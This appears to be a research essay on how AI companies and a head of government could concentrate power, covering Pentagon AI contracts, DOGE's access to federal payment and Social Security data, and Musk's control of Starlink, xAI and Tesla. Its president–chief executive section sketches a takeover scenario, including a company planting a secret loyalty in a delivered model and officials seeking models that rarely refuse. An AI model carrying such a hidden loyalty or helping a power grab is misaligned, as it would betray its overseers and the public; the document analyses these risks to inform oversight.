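In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO 2025). The contracts run for two years and are prototype agreements outside the standard procurement rules, according to The Decoder.

For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a lawsuit. All four agreements provide for the company and the Pentagon to share information. Under one passage, reproduced by the AI Now Institute, the companies are expected to help the Pentagon understand the risks of coming models and "avoid strategic surprise". The companies selling the models would therefore also advise the Pentagon on which risks to worry about. The institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, doubts that they are fit for the job, since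 OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' networks during tests.

Civilian agencies have paid almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. The companies presumably set the price that low so that agencies would come to depend on their products, much as software firms give free copies to students.

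### Who depends on whom

A two-year, $200 million contract pays at most $100 million a year on average. That is about 0.15% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate, and 0.4% of OpenAI's at its February 2026 rate. Neither company needs the money, so a government can't control them just by threatening to stop paying.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted to keep its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded a model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic had an unusually strong position because its model was the only one the Pentagon was relying on for this work, but it still couldn't make the Pentagon accept its terms. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed up OpenAI.

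*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. Michael called relying on one model a mistake. He has an obvious interest in saying the change went well, but even by his account it took more than six months. The Pentagon has been dividing its business among several companies. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported in August that Pentagon staff could choose among three companies' models.

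Ordinary federal contracts let the government cancel for its own convenience, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. Prototype agreements can have different exit terms, so officials need to check each one. The time needed to replace a model probably limits the government more than the contract does.

Officials are relying more on AI. One told Vincent that staff must run work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. Another pays for Claude at home and finishes in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. This reliance doesn't give any one company much power while there are three suppliers. But if one company's model became far better than the others, as in Cotra's scenario, officials couldn't switch suppliers without losing the time they save.

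For now, these contracts give the government more power over its suppliers than the reverse. But Anthropic's refusal cost it very little revenue, and its sales kept growing quickly. A company that doesn't need the government's money can afford to refuse its requests, whether lawful or unlawful.

### A president and a chief executive

A head of government might prefer a compliant company as a partner. According to nonplus, such an alliance is more likely to succeed than a company acting alone, and comparing the partners' assets shows why.

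| | Head of government | Head of an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Has | Legal authority, soldiers, police, power over regulators | Models, engineers, computing, a large audience |
| Lacks | Staff who will reliably carry out unlawful orders | Any lawful claim to obedience outside the company |
| Can offer | Contracts, protection from prosecution, trouble for rivals | AI that doesn't refuse, secret analysis, slanted answers |

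Such an alliance could develop through requests that each sound reasonable. The president first makes one company the main supplier to the army and police, perhaps for efficiency. Officials then ask for a version that refuses fewer instructions, because refusals waste time. The company's AI gradually takes over work that people used to do. When the president finally gives an unlawful order, few people are left whose refusal would matter. Amodei similarly worries that automated drone armies might obey orders that trained soldiers would reject. He thinks AI's speed and power create "a perfect storm for a surprise seizure of power".

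*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an updated OpenAI contract with the Pentagon, released through Biddle's lawsuit, called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was a draft and that OpenAI rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. An army has good reasons to want fewer refusals. For example, a bomb disposal team needs a model that will discuss explosives. But reducing refusals would also remove a safeguard if somebody later gave the model an unlawful order.

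A president and an AI company's chief executive who plotted a power grab together couldn't sue each other over a broken promise, so each would have to worry about betrayal. The company's bargaining position is strongest before it delivers the model. After that, the company can't alter a classified copy or shut it down, and the president could seize the company or have prosecutors pursue the chief executive. The chief executive could guard against this by planting a secret loyalty in the model before delivery. A president who suspected that would want independent engineers to inspect the model, and they might expose the plot.

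The president and the founder would also have different deadlines, because a president's term ends while a founder with voting control can stay for decades. The founder might therefore prefer to wait for a safer moment. A presidential pardon would protect the founder only from federal charges, and a later president could still be hostile. But the alliance could hold for a while even without trust, because each would know enough to ruin the other and the president would keep needing newer models. Musk's work for the government in 2025 is the nearest recent example of a close partnership between a president and the head of an AI company, though it began openly.

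### Rivals who sometimes agree

Competition among AI companies limits what any one of them can do to a government. It also helps a head of government find a partner, because a company that refuses may be replaced by one that accepts.

Suppose a president could approach five companies in turn, each with a 20% chance of agreeing to an unlawful plan. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is about 67%. If the plan needed all five, the chance would be about 0.03%. But if each company that refuses has a 50% chance of exposing the plan, and exposure ends it, the chance of finding one partner falls from 67% to about 33%. The president would do better to ask for something that sounds like ordinary customer service.

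The companies compete in politics as well as in business. Money from Anthropic and from Brockman went to opposite sides of the Bores race. In August 2026 Altman criticised people so worried about AI that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, took this as a reference to Amodei.

Three weeks later Amodei called for a slowdown, Altman backed him within hours, and the companies then signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that their leaders again called for limits on the same day, 30 November. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Demis Hassabis endorsed a global pact to keep humans in control. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also all opposed SB 1047.

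So the companies can agree on policy when their interests or fears coincide. They did this in public, where critics could respond. A secret agreement to help a president would be harder to reach and to keep, since any company could gain a great deal by reporting the others.

### Sacks's charge against Amodei

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or regulators meant to restrain it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accused Amodei of attempting this with his November 2026 proposals for a law on frontier AI.

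In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on the speed of development. VandeHei and Allen report that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases.

Sacks argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, especially if they sell a single family of models, while the many small businesses that customise models can't. A compliance cost of $50 million a year, for instance, would be 0.07% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate, but would bankrupt most startups. In September, Sacks had already suggested that a researcher's widely reported resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI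 panic as political ploy for major players*.

Sacks's argument about costs depends on which models the law covers. Amodei's June proposals required testing only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A high threshold would exempt nearly all small businesses, and anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested. If the threshold were low, Sacks would be right. Some safety advocates want to cover smaller models too, because users can download them and remove their safeguards.

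Amodei argues that competition pushes companies to take risks that none would choose alone, and that only a law can bind them all. He rejects a complete pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead. Anthropic has already accepted some of the burdens by letting outside evaluators work inside the company and delaying training of its next model by six weeks. This is some evidence that Amodei is sincere, but even if he is, his proposal could still favour him.

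The compulsory wait might favour Anthropic. If every company has to wait equally long, a company that is three months ahead stays three months ahead. But slower progress would reduce the advantage an insider could exploit. If the wait meant that capability doubled every three months instead of every month, a three-month lead would make the leader twice as capable as its rival instead of eight times as capable.

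In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous, but he points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Evaluators inside a company could do little to restrain a chief executive who could dismiss them.

Giving the government power to block a model helps against a company acting alone, but it also lets a president trade approval for favours. A chief executive whose next model is waiting for approval has a strong reason to help the president. Amodei's June proposals would have limited the power to four dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and required safeguards against political favouritism. Without such safeguards, the president could approve a cooperative company's model in a week and keep its rivals waiting.

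## What the Department of Government Efficiency showed

In January 2025 President Trump gave Elon Musk, who already controlled xAI, a leading role in the new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Within two weeks, one of its recruits had an account on the systems that pay most of the US government's bills. Musk left the government at the end of May, and a week later he and Trump were threatening each other in public.

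### An adviser without authority

Trump created DOGE by executive order on 20 January, his first day in office. The order renamed a White House technology office the US DOGE Service and added a temporary organisation to it, due to end on 4 July 2026. Despite its name, DOGE was not a department, which only Congress can create. Agencies had to set up their own DOGE teams. The order also told agency heads to give the service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems, according to *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

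Trump's transition team had announced that Musk would lead DOGE (Fortune, 2025). But in February a White House official swore in *Declaration of Joshua Fisher* (Fisher, 2025) that Musk didn't work for DOGE. Fisher said Musk was a senior adviser to the president, with no "actual or formal authority" to make government decisions. Musk was also a special government employee, a status for people who work for the government for no more than 130 days in a year.

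The distinction mattered because the Constitution sets out how a president must appoint people who exercise major government power, usually with the Senate's approval. Advisers don't need that approval. The White House's description was also partly true, because Musk's instructions worked only where an agency's leaders went along with them. In February the government emailed federal workers to ask what they had done the previous week, and Musk said that anyone who didn't reply would be treated as having resigned. The heads of the FBI and the Pentagon told their staff not to answer.

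### What the recruits could open

Accounts of DOGE's access to the Treasury's payment systems conflicted from the start. Officials said DOGE could only read the systems, while some news reports said it could also change them, and both accounts were partly right.

Most federal agencies pay their bills through Treasury. An agency approves a payment and submits it through the Secure Payment System. A second system checks it and passes it to the Federal Reserve, which sends the money, and a third records it. According to GAO's preliminary findings, Treasury gave one DOGE recruit, "employee B", an account that could view, copy and print data in all three systems. On 31 January an administrator misread a request that had gone through several versions and let the account change data in the Secure Payment System. Treasury staff corrected this within a day. Employee B hadn't used the system in the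 meantime, and GAO found no sign of changed data.

"Employee A" had no account but could ask staff to open any payment system and show them the data. This left no log in employee A's name, so GAO couldn't establish which systems the employee saw.

| System | Who had access | What they could do | When (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Payment System | Employee B | Read personal data; also write, by mistake, for up to a day | 31 January to 6 February |
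| Payment Automation Manager (the second system) | Employee B | Read personal data | 31 January to 6 February |
| Central Accounting Reporting System (the third) | Employee B | Read data, but not personal data | 3 to 6 February |
| Any Treasury payment system | Employee A | Watch staff use it | Unclear; in post from 23 January to 6 June |
| Records of Social Security numbers | Social Security's DOGE team | Search personal data | Until 24 March; allowed again from 6 June |
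| Ten other sets of Social Security data | One team member | Search personal data, but never did | 26 March to 2 April |
| Social Security call-centre system | One team member | See personal data; nobody knows whether they did | 9 April to 11 June |

The write access was the most alarming item on this list because it covered payment amounts. But an altered payment would not have matched the records of the agency that approved it, so somebody would probably have noticed, though perhaps only after the money had been sent.

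Senior officials at both agencies had resisted. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) quotes a complaint that David Lebryk, Treasury's top career official, refused to give Trump's transition team the data and was then pushed out. At Social Security, DOGE staff asked for "unprecedented" access and career officials resigned after a standoff, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (Heytens, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026). A new acting head then gave DOGE access.

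Much less is certain about other agencies. According to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*, health department officials gave DOGE access to records of Medicare patients' names, Social Security numbers and treatment, and the Labor Department opened its financial system to DOGE. At the government's personnel office, DOGE staff reportedly had administrator rights, which could let them change records as well as read them. The digital-rights group EFF was still fighting that access in court in April 2026 (EFF 2026).

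GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published in September, looked at six more agencies. Four said their DOGE teams together had access to more than 23 systems, but didn't provide enough records for GAO to determine what the teams could do in those systems. The other two didn't answer GAO's questions about access. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that two agencies disputed GAO's right to investigate.

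GAO found that between 16 April and 25 July 2025, DOGE staff did not access any systems at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between workers and employers. However, a whistleblower at the board had alleged that DOGE engineers took data in early March, before the period GAO examined, so the finding doesn't settle whether they did.

### Data outside approved systems

Employee B emailed payment information to another agency's DOGE team without encrypting it or getting approval. Treasury's security software didn't block the message. Employee B also never signed the security rules or completed the training, and left without an exit interview.

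The best-documented transfers took place at Social Security. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected several of its statements to the courts in a notice, which a lawyer for the plaintiffs in *AFSCME v. SSA* forwarded to the appeals court (Swift, 2026). According to the notice, members of the DOGE team shared data between 7 and 17 March 2025 through Cloudflare, an outside company whose server Social Security hadn't approved. The agency couldn't tell what they had shared or whether it was still on the server.

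On 3 March a team member had also emailed the Department of Homeland Security an encrypted file that probably contained the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. The team member copied in Steve Davis, a senior DOGE adviser who also ran Musk's tunnelling firm, The Boring Company. Social Security couldn't open the file or find out whether Davis had the password.

An activist group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states asked two team members to analyse voter rolls. One of them signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with the group without going through Social Security's approval process. The agency found no evidence that its data had reached the group, and referred the matter to the office that investigates political activity by federal employees.

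American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* describes more serious allegations by two whistleblowers. Social Security's chief data officer, Charles Borges, said DOGE had put a copy of Numident, the database of every Social Security number ever issued, on a cloud server without the required monitoring. The second whistleblower said a former DOGE engineer had claimed to have Numident on a thumb drive, planned to use it at a new private employer, and expected a pardon if this was illegal. American Oversight, a watchdog group suing for the records, thinks the January notice seemingly confirmed Borges's account. But the notice describes the use of Cloudflare and includes no statement that anyone put Numident there, so it may concern a different transfer.

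### Rulings for and against

| Dispute | Rulings against DOGE or Musk | Rulings in their favour |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury payments | A New York judge barred DOGE staff in February 2025 | Another judge admitted one vetted employee in April and relaxed the ban further in May |
| Social Security data | A Maryland judge barred the DOGE team in March 2025, and an appeals court kept the ban in April | The Supreme Court suspended the ban in June 2025, and the appeals court cancelled it in April 2026 |
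| Personnel records | A New York judge restricted access in June 2025 | She had earlier declined to impose an immediate ban |
| Musk's role at USAID, the foreign aid agency | A Maryland judge found it probably unconstitutional in March 2025 | An appeals court suspended the ruling the same month |
| Musk's power across agencies | A Washington judge let 14 states' case proceed in May 2025 | She had refused to block DOGE's access in February |

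DOGE moved faster than the courts, even though the courts acted quickly by their own standards. Employee B had already resigned when the New York judge barred DOGE staff from Treasury's payment systems. At Social Security, the ban began on 20 March, but a team member was still searching personal data at about 9:30 a.m. on 24 March. The agency then gave two team members new access to personal data during the ban, although it had told them about the ban.

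The appeals court cancelled the ban but held that the plaintiffs could sue. Heytens and colleagues compared DOGE to a "nosy janitor" whom a psychiatrist lets read a patient's private journal. This harms the patient even if the janitor never repeats a word. That reasoning makes it easier to challenge a future insider who only looks at government files, if somebody finds out.

Disputes over Musk's own role have moved more slowly. In a case about USAID, Judge Theodore Chuang worried that a president could avoid the Constitution's appointment rules by letting advisers "exercise significant authority" in place of properly appointed officials, CBS News reported. In February 2026 he ordered Musk to testify, but an appeals court blocked the order a month later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk Deposition Blocked by Appeals Court in DOGE Fight* (2026), by which time USAID had been closed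 for months.

### Other companies' AI

DOGE used AI from several companies, including Musk's competitors. At the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, it introduced a chatbot that ran on models from Anthropic and Meta. DOGE staff choosing which humanities grants to cancel asked ChatGPT whether each one involved diversity. DOGE staff at the Education Department reportedly analysed sensitive spending data with AI software on Microsoft's cloud.

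Some of this work was poor. An engineer at the Department of Veterans Affairs wrote a program that used AI to pick contracts to cancel. ProPublica found that it read only the beginning of each contract and got some of their values badly wrong, in one case listing a $35,000 contract as worth $34 million. DOGE also built a tool to find regulations that the government could abolish. The Washington Post reported that it was supposed to help eliminate half of about 200,000 federal rules.

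Grok was the main exception to DOGE's use of models from xAI's rivals. Reuters reported in May 2025 that DOGE staff were using a customised version of Grok to analyse government data and had encouraged the Department of Homeland Security to adopt it. Homeland Security denied that anyone had pushed its staff to use Grok. If xAI had kept non-public data from this work, it could have gained an advantage over competitors, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

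None of these tools got DOGE into the payment systems. An official approved a request, and an administrator created an account.

### The break with Trump

Musk had his farewell at the White House on 30 May 2025, 130 days after the inauguration. He had begun to attack Trump's tax and spending bill, and on 5 June the quarrel became personal. Trump suggested saving billions by ending Musk's government subsidies and contracts. SpaceX alone had about $22 billion in federal contracts. Musk said SpaceX would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which carries NASA's astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. Tesla's shares fell 14% that day.

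Neither man carried out his threat. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the government couldn't do without most of them. The Pentagon even announced its contract with xAI in July. Musk's rockets probably protected him much better than Grok did, since the Pentagon was also buying AI from three of xAI's competitors.

DOGE kept its access after the friendship ended. On 6 June, the day after the quarrel, the Supreme Court ruled that Social Security's DOGE team could have the records it needed for its work, according to SCOTUSblog. Hager (2025) reported in *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* that several members of the team later took permanent jobs at the agency, including as its top technology officials.

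In November 2025 the head of the government's personnel office said that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body. By April 2026 Social Security had no DOGE team, according to the Social Security Administration's *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay the Court's April 14 Order* (2026). The temporary organisation expired on schedule that July. The health department's DOGE work was continuing when Bloomberg Law reported on it, but the Labor Department said its DOGE staff had gone by autumn 2025.

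### Which of Musk's advantages mattered

DOGE needed the president's authority, which gave it a legal claim to enter agencies. When career officials resisted, the administration could put someone more cooperative in charge of an agency such as Social Security, which an AI company can't do.

Even so, a president's general support isn't enough. In 1982 Ronald Reagan asked the businessman J. Peter Grace to lead a survey of government waste, with about 2,000 volunteers from private companies. They produced almost 2,500 recommendations, and Congress ignored most of those that needed its approval. Unlike Grace, Musk had recruits working inside the agencies and an order that gave them access to the agencies' systems.

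Musk spent more than $250 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election, which probably helped him get the job of running DOGE. But a donation of that size wasn't required, because Trump first chose Vivek Ramaswamy to run DOGE with Musk, and Ramaswamy had given nothing comparable.

**Staff from Musk's companies** gave him more control than his title did. Davis had worked for him for two decades. Marko Elez, identified in court papers as the Treasury recruit mistakenly given write access, had worked at SpaceX and X. People like these could start within days and already knew how Musk liked to work. But the other Treasury recruit, Tom Krause, ran an unrelated software company, and Leland Dudek, the acting head of Social Security who opened its records, had been a civil servant there. A president with a different adviser could have found other willing people, though perhaps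 not as quickly.

**Owning an AI company** seems to have made the least difference. DOGE could buy the AI it needed, and most of what it did required only an account and a willing official. Someone with the president's backing but no AI company could therefore have done nearly the same. Sooknanan (2026), in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, describes federal agencies combining citizens' private data in one central database over the previous year, almost all of it after Musk had left. This is an imperfect test because DOGE helped start the project.

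### Eleven days in

Sceptics expect such things to take years, but Musk, the owner of an AI company, had one of his former engineers inside the Treasury's payment systems 11 days after the inauguration. However, that access depended on President Trump, and a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation calls Musk the "sorcerer's apprentice", with Trump as the sorcerer. Judges limited the access, and Musk lost his own place in the government as soon as his term as an adviser ended.

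The second reading fits Musk's position better. He couldn't have kept DOGE going against Trump's wishes, and the recruits who stayed worked for agencies that Trump controlled. But it is less reassuring about Trump, who kept the access, the staff and the right to choose another partner.

DOGE also achieved less than its access would suggest. It claimed to have saved tens of billions of dollars, but GAO found that some of the savings never happened (Robles, 2026, *DOGE took credit for savings that never happened, watchdog finds*). Dudek told Hager that the team at Social Security were people "who didn't know what they were doing". They spent much of their time looking for fraud they couldn't find.

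Better AI could remove some of that weakness. Employee B had only days to study copies of the source code of three payment systems. A capable model could read the code in an afternoon and explain how payments move, which might take a new engineer months to learn. More AI workers would also reduce the need for loyal recruits, if officials agreed to give the AI accounts. Owning an AI company could then matter much more than it did in 2025, particularly if its best model was not for sale.

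The executive order gave the department access to the agencies, but it also made the effort public, and opponents went to court within weeks. Plotters who wanted secrecy would have to do without such an order and persuade or deceive each agency separately. However, they might not need to stay hidden for long. The Justice Department took ten months to tell a court about the Cloudflare transfers, and did so only after Social Security had reviewed its own records.

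DOGE is weaker evidence about whether officials would obey someone who was openly seizing power. Its staff acted for an elected president, and many of the people who let them in could reasonably think they had to. In March 2025, Washington's police helped DOGE staff enter the US Institute of Peace after its leaders had kept them out, but the officers also had reason to believe the government was entitled to the building. Elsewhere, many of the officials who objected resigned, which kept them from taking part but left their jobs open to people who would.

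## Robots, satellites, vehicles and social platforms under common ownership

When Musk left the government in 2025, he kept his satellites, social network, car company and AI developer. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta also own physical networks or platforms that a rogue group would need many years to build. Whether these assets help an insider depends partly on who can give the orders.

### Who owns what

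Musk's AI company, xAI, took over his social network, X, on 28 March 2025. SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026, according to the prospectus cited in Development Corporate's *The Common Control Troika*. The second deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses.

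| Group | Owns outright | Owns in part, or shares a chief executive with |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | xAI, X, Starlink | Tesla (Musk runs both) |
| Alphabet | Google DeepMind, Android, YouTube | Waymo (a majority), Anthropic, SpaceX |
| Amazon | Its cloud business, warehouse robots and Leo satellites | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Scale AI (49%, without votes) |

The merger lets Musk pay for AI with money from satellite subscriptions. According to figures the investor Tunguz took from SpaceX's filing, Starlink made an operating profit of about $4.4 billion in 2025, while the AI business lost about $6.4 billion. AI also accounted for $12.7 billion of the group's $20.7 billion in capital spending. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such sister business, so they have to raise that money from outsiders.

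### Orders and requests

An owner can change a product overnight. In February 2023, Platformer reported that Musk was annoyed because a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl had got more views than his own. About 80 engineers worked on the problem, and by the next day X's software was multiplying the ranking score of Musk's posts by 1,000. This didn't guarantee that people would agree with the posts, and the experiments on ranked feeds had mixed results.

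Common control is a looser arrangement in which one person can outvote everyone else at two legally separate companies, as Musk could at xAI and SpaceX before they merged. He could effectively act for both sides in a deal between them, though each company still had its own creditors and minority shareholders.

Tesla doesn't quite fit that description. Musk is its chief executive, but in late 2025 he held only 13% to 20% of it, depending on how one counts restricted shares and options. He can tell Tesla's engineers to build a robot, but he can only ask the company to give its robots to SpaceX, because its directors have duties to the other shareholders.

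Musk's requests carry a lot of weight, however. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders voted on whether the company should invest in xAI. More voted for than against, but abstentions counted as opposition, so the proposal failed. The vote was advisory, and two months later Tesla agreed to invest $2 billion. At the price used in the merger of SpaceX and xAI, that stake was worth about 0.16% of the combined company.

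Musk evidently thinks his control of Tesla is too weak. In October 2025 he told investors that he was uncomfortable building a "robot army" at a company that could remove him. Shareholders then approved a pay plan that could raise his stake to about a quarter. Bloomberg reported that he might want to merge Tesla with SpaceX. That merger would be far more complicated than the xAI deal, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

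Google's stake in Anthropic shows that a minority shareholder may have little power over a company. According to court filings obtained by The New York Times in March 2025, Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could own no more than 15%, and had no votes, board seat or right to observe board meetings. Google can sell its shares or ask Anthropic to change a model, but it can't order the change. Anthropic issues non-voting shares mainly to business partners, and these generally become voting shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them. These shares make up only about 5% of the company, so either Google's stake has shrunk a lot or Google also holds other shares.

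Other stakes link the same few companies. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after its October 2025 restructuring, and agreed the next month to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Later fundraising has probably diluted the older stakes. These stakes give insiders at Anthropic or OpenAI no control over their investors' machines, so Amodei can't command Amazon's robots just because Amazon owns shares in Anthropic.

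A supply contract entitles the customer only to what the supplier has agreed to provide. Anthropic can insist on the computing capacity SpaceX owes it under their contract, but if SpaceX gives 90 days' notice to end it, Anthropic can only ask SpaceX to reconsider. The customer's position is even weaker when the contract is secret and the two sides disagree about who controls the service, as happened with Ukraine.

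### What Musk refused Ukraine in 2022

SpaceX switched on Starlink in Ukraine in February 2022, within days of Russia's invasion. By August the country had more than 20,000 terminals, and soldiers were using them to direct artillery and fly drones.

That September, Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet in Crimea and asked Musk to extend coverage to the coast there. He refused. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage during the attack, but Isaacson soon withdrew this and said there had been no coverage to turn off. Musk said US sanctions prevented SpaceX from providing coverage there without the government's approval. A Ukrainian who took part in the operation still says the connection was cut while the boats were on their way. All sides agree that the decision to refuse was Musk's. About a month later, Ukraine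 attacked the same fleet with redesigned boats, so the refusal only delayed the attack.

A second case from the same autumn would be more serious if true. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in areas Ukraine was trying to retake, including part of the Kherson region. According to its sources, at least 100 terminals lost service, troops lost contact with their drones, and an attempt to surround a Russian position failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

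The Pentagon tried to remove the risk by agreeing in June 2023 to buy Starlink service for Ukraine, including 400 to 500 terminals whose coverage it would control. Those were a small fraction of the terminals in the country, many of which Poland was paying for. SpaceX also created Starshield, a version of Starlink for governments and armies. Musk said that Starlink should stay civilian and that the US government would own and control Starshield.

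### The speed limit of October 2026

In mid-October 2026, Ukraine's Starshield terminals began losing their connection whenever they moved faster than about 160 km/h. Drones stopped in mid-flight and fell, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine*. The limit also hampered Ukraine's interceptors against Russian attack drones. An interceptor covers 40 kilometres in six minutes at 400 km/h, but needs 15 minutes at 160 km/h. Some Russian jet drones can fly at 600 km/h.

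The timing made people suspicious because President Trump had just announced a deal to buy Russian diesel and was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries, according to CNA's *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal, Musk says Kyiv violated terms* (2026). Service recovered after about ten days. In return, the Swiss newspaper NZZ reported, Ukraine had to promise to stop striking Russian oil facilities.

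Nobody has publicly accepted responsibility for restricting Ukraine's access to SpaceX's satellite network. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cited officials who blamed the White House. Four days later, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* cited sources who attributed the decision to Musk. The other accounts in the table come from *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (Mollman, 2026).

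| Who | Account of the October limit |
|---|---|
| Musk | The US military and ultimately the president decide any limits on Starshield |
| Trump | "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon" |
| Marco Rubio, the secretary of state | Nobody at the White House ordered it |
| Officials who spoke to Reuters | The order came from inside the White House |
| People who spoke to CBS News | Musk decided |
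| SpaceX executives and defence officials, speaking privately to lawmakers | The White House decided |

The Wall Street Journal also reported that Musk gave the order after discussing the matter with Trump. It said Trump telephoned Musk on 21 October to ask him to lift the limit, and the next day Trump said that Musk had "put it back". This is hard to reconcile with Musk's claim that the government controls the system, and suggests that SpaceX at least operates the controls, whoever decides how to use them.

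Musk said SpaceX had closed a loophole in commercial Starlink because Ukraine was using it for drone strikes, in breach of the terms of service. Ukraine disputes this, and an adviser to President Zelensky said existing restrictions already prevented such use.

The Starshield disruptions returned in November while US negotiators were meeting Vladimir Putin. Zelensky said the military had found "systematic speed restrictions", and SpaceX replied that nothing had changed (Altman, 2026, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*). A Ukrainian official said every Starshield mission was failing by the third day (Katola, 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*). On 2 December, the two sides still disagreed about who had imposed the limit, or whether it was a technical fault (Vivdych, 2026, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*).

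If Musk acted alone, a private owner changed how a state fought a war, despite a contract meant to prevent that. If the White House gave the order, SpaceX's network let a president put pressure on an ally and deny doing so. The second explanation fits the scenario of an alliance between a president and a chief executive better than that of a company acting alone. In both cases, the pressure probably worked if NZZ's account of the promise is right. But Ukraine was unusually vulnerable because it was fighting for survival and had no comparable network to switch to.

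In July 2025 a failure in SpaceX's internal software took down most of Starlink for about two and a half hours. An engineer with access to that software could presumably cause a similar outage on purpose, though colleagues would start restoring the service immediately.

### Looking for other suppliers

Ukraine's access depends on an agreement with the US government that ends in mid-2027, and Ukraine is trying to extend it, according to Militarnyi's *Starshield Contract Expires in 2027* (2026). Ukraine is also developing its own satellites, but Altman reports that they won't come close to replacing SpaceX's. The European Union has ordered a network of about 290 satellites, but doesn't expect full service until around 2030. *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) describes armed forces rushing to find alternatives.

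Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, wrote to Musk on 20 November, threatening to restrict money for SpaceX's systems until the company explained the changes. Congress could do this by "ring fencing" the funds, which means withholding them until SpaceX meets set conditions. It hasn't done so yet, and Himes may not have the votes. Mollman also points out that the US military still depends on SpaceX.

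Himes wrote that the affair "calls into question every contract" between the government and SpaceX. Common ownership increases the number of services an owner can threaten to withdraw, but it also gives a government more to retaliate against. For example, in August 2024 X had no legal representative in Brazil and was refusing Supreme Court orders to block accounts. Justice Alexandre de Moraes banned X and froze the local bank accounts of Starlink, which then belonged to a different company from X. Starlink said at first that it wouldn't block X for its customers, but gave in within days. The court took about $3.3 million from the two companies to pay X's fines, and X returned in October after complying with the orders.

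### Counting the machines

SpaceX had about 9,600 Starlink satellites in orbit at the end of March 2026 and roughly 11,150 by October. Amazon had launched just over 200 by February. Musk already has the satellites, though the sceptics are right that such assets are slow to gather. SpaceX has needed more than seven years to build its network, even with its own rockets.

Waymo's fleet is harder to count. A recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 of its vehicles. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company gives more than half a million rides a week, which would take about 3,600 cars if each gave 20 rides a day. Tesla had sold nearly nine million cars by the end of 2025, and it can send new software to most of them.

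Humanoid robots are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025, mostly Chinese models, and that Tesla shipped about 150. Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla's robots weren't yet doing a significant amount of work in its factories. Production has probably grown since then, but from a very low base.

| Machines | Number | Use as force | What an insider could deny |
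|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink satellites | About 11,150 | None directly, though armies use them to guide weapons | Communications for an army or a remote region |
| Waymo cars | About 3,600 (estimate) | Ramming, probably once | Rides, and the use of blocked roads |
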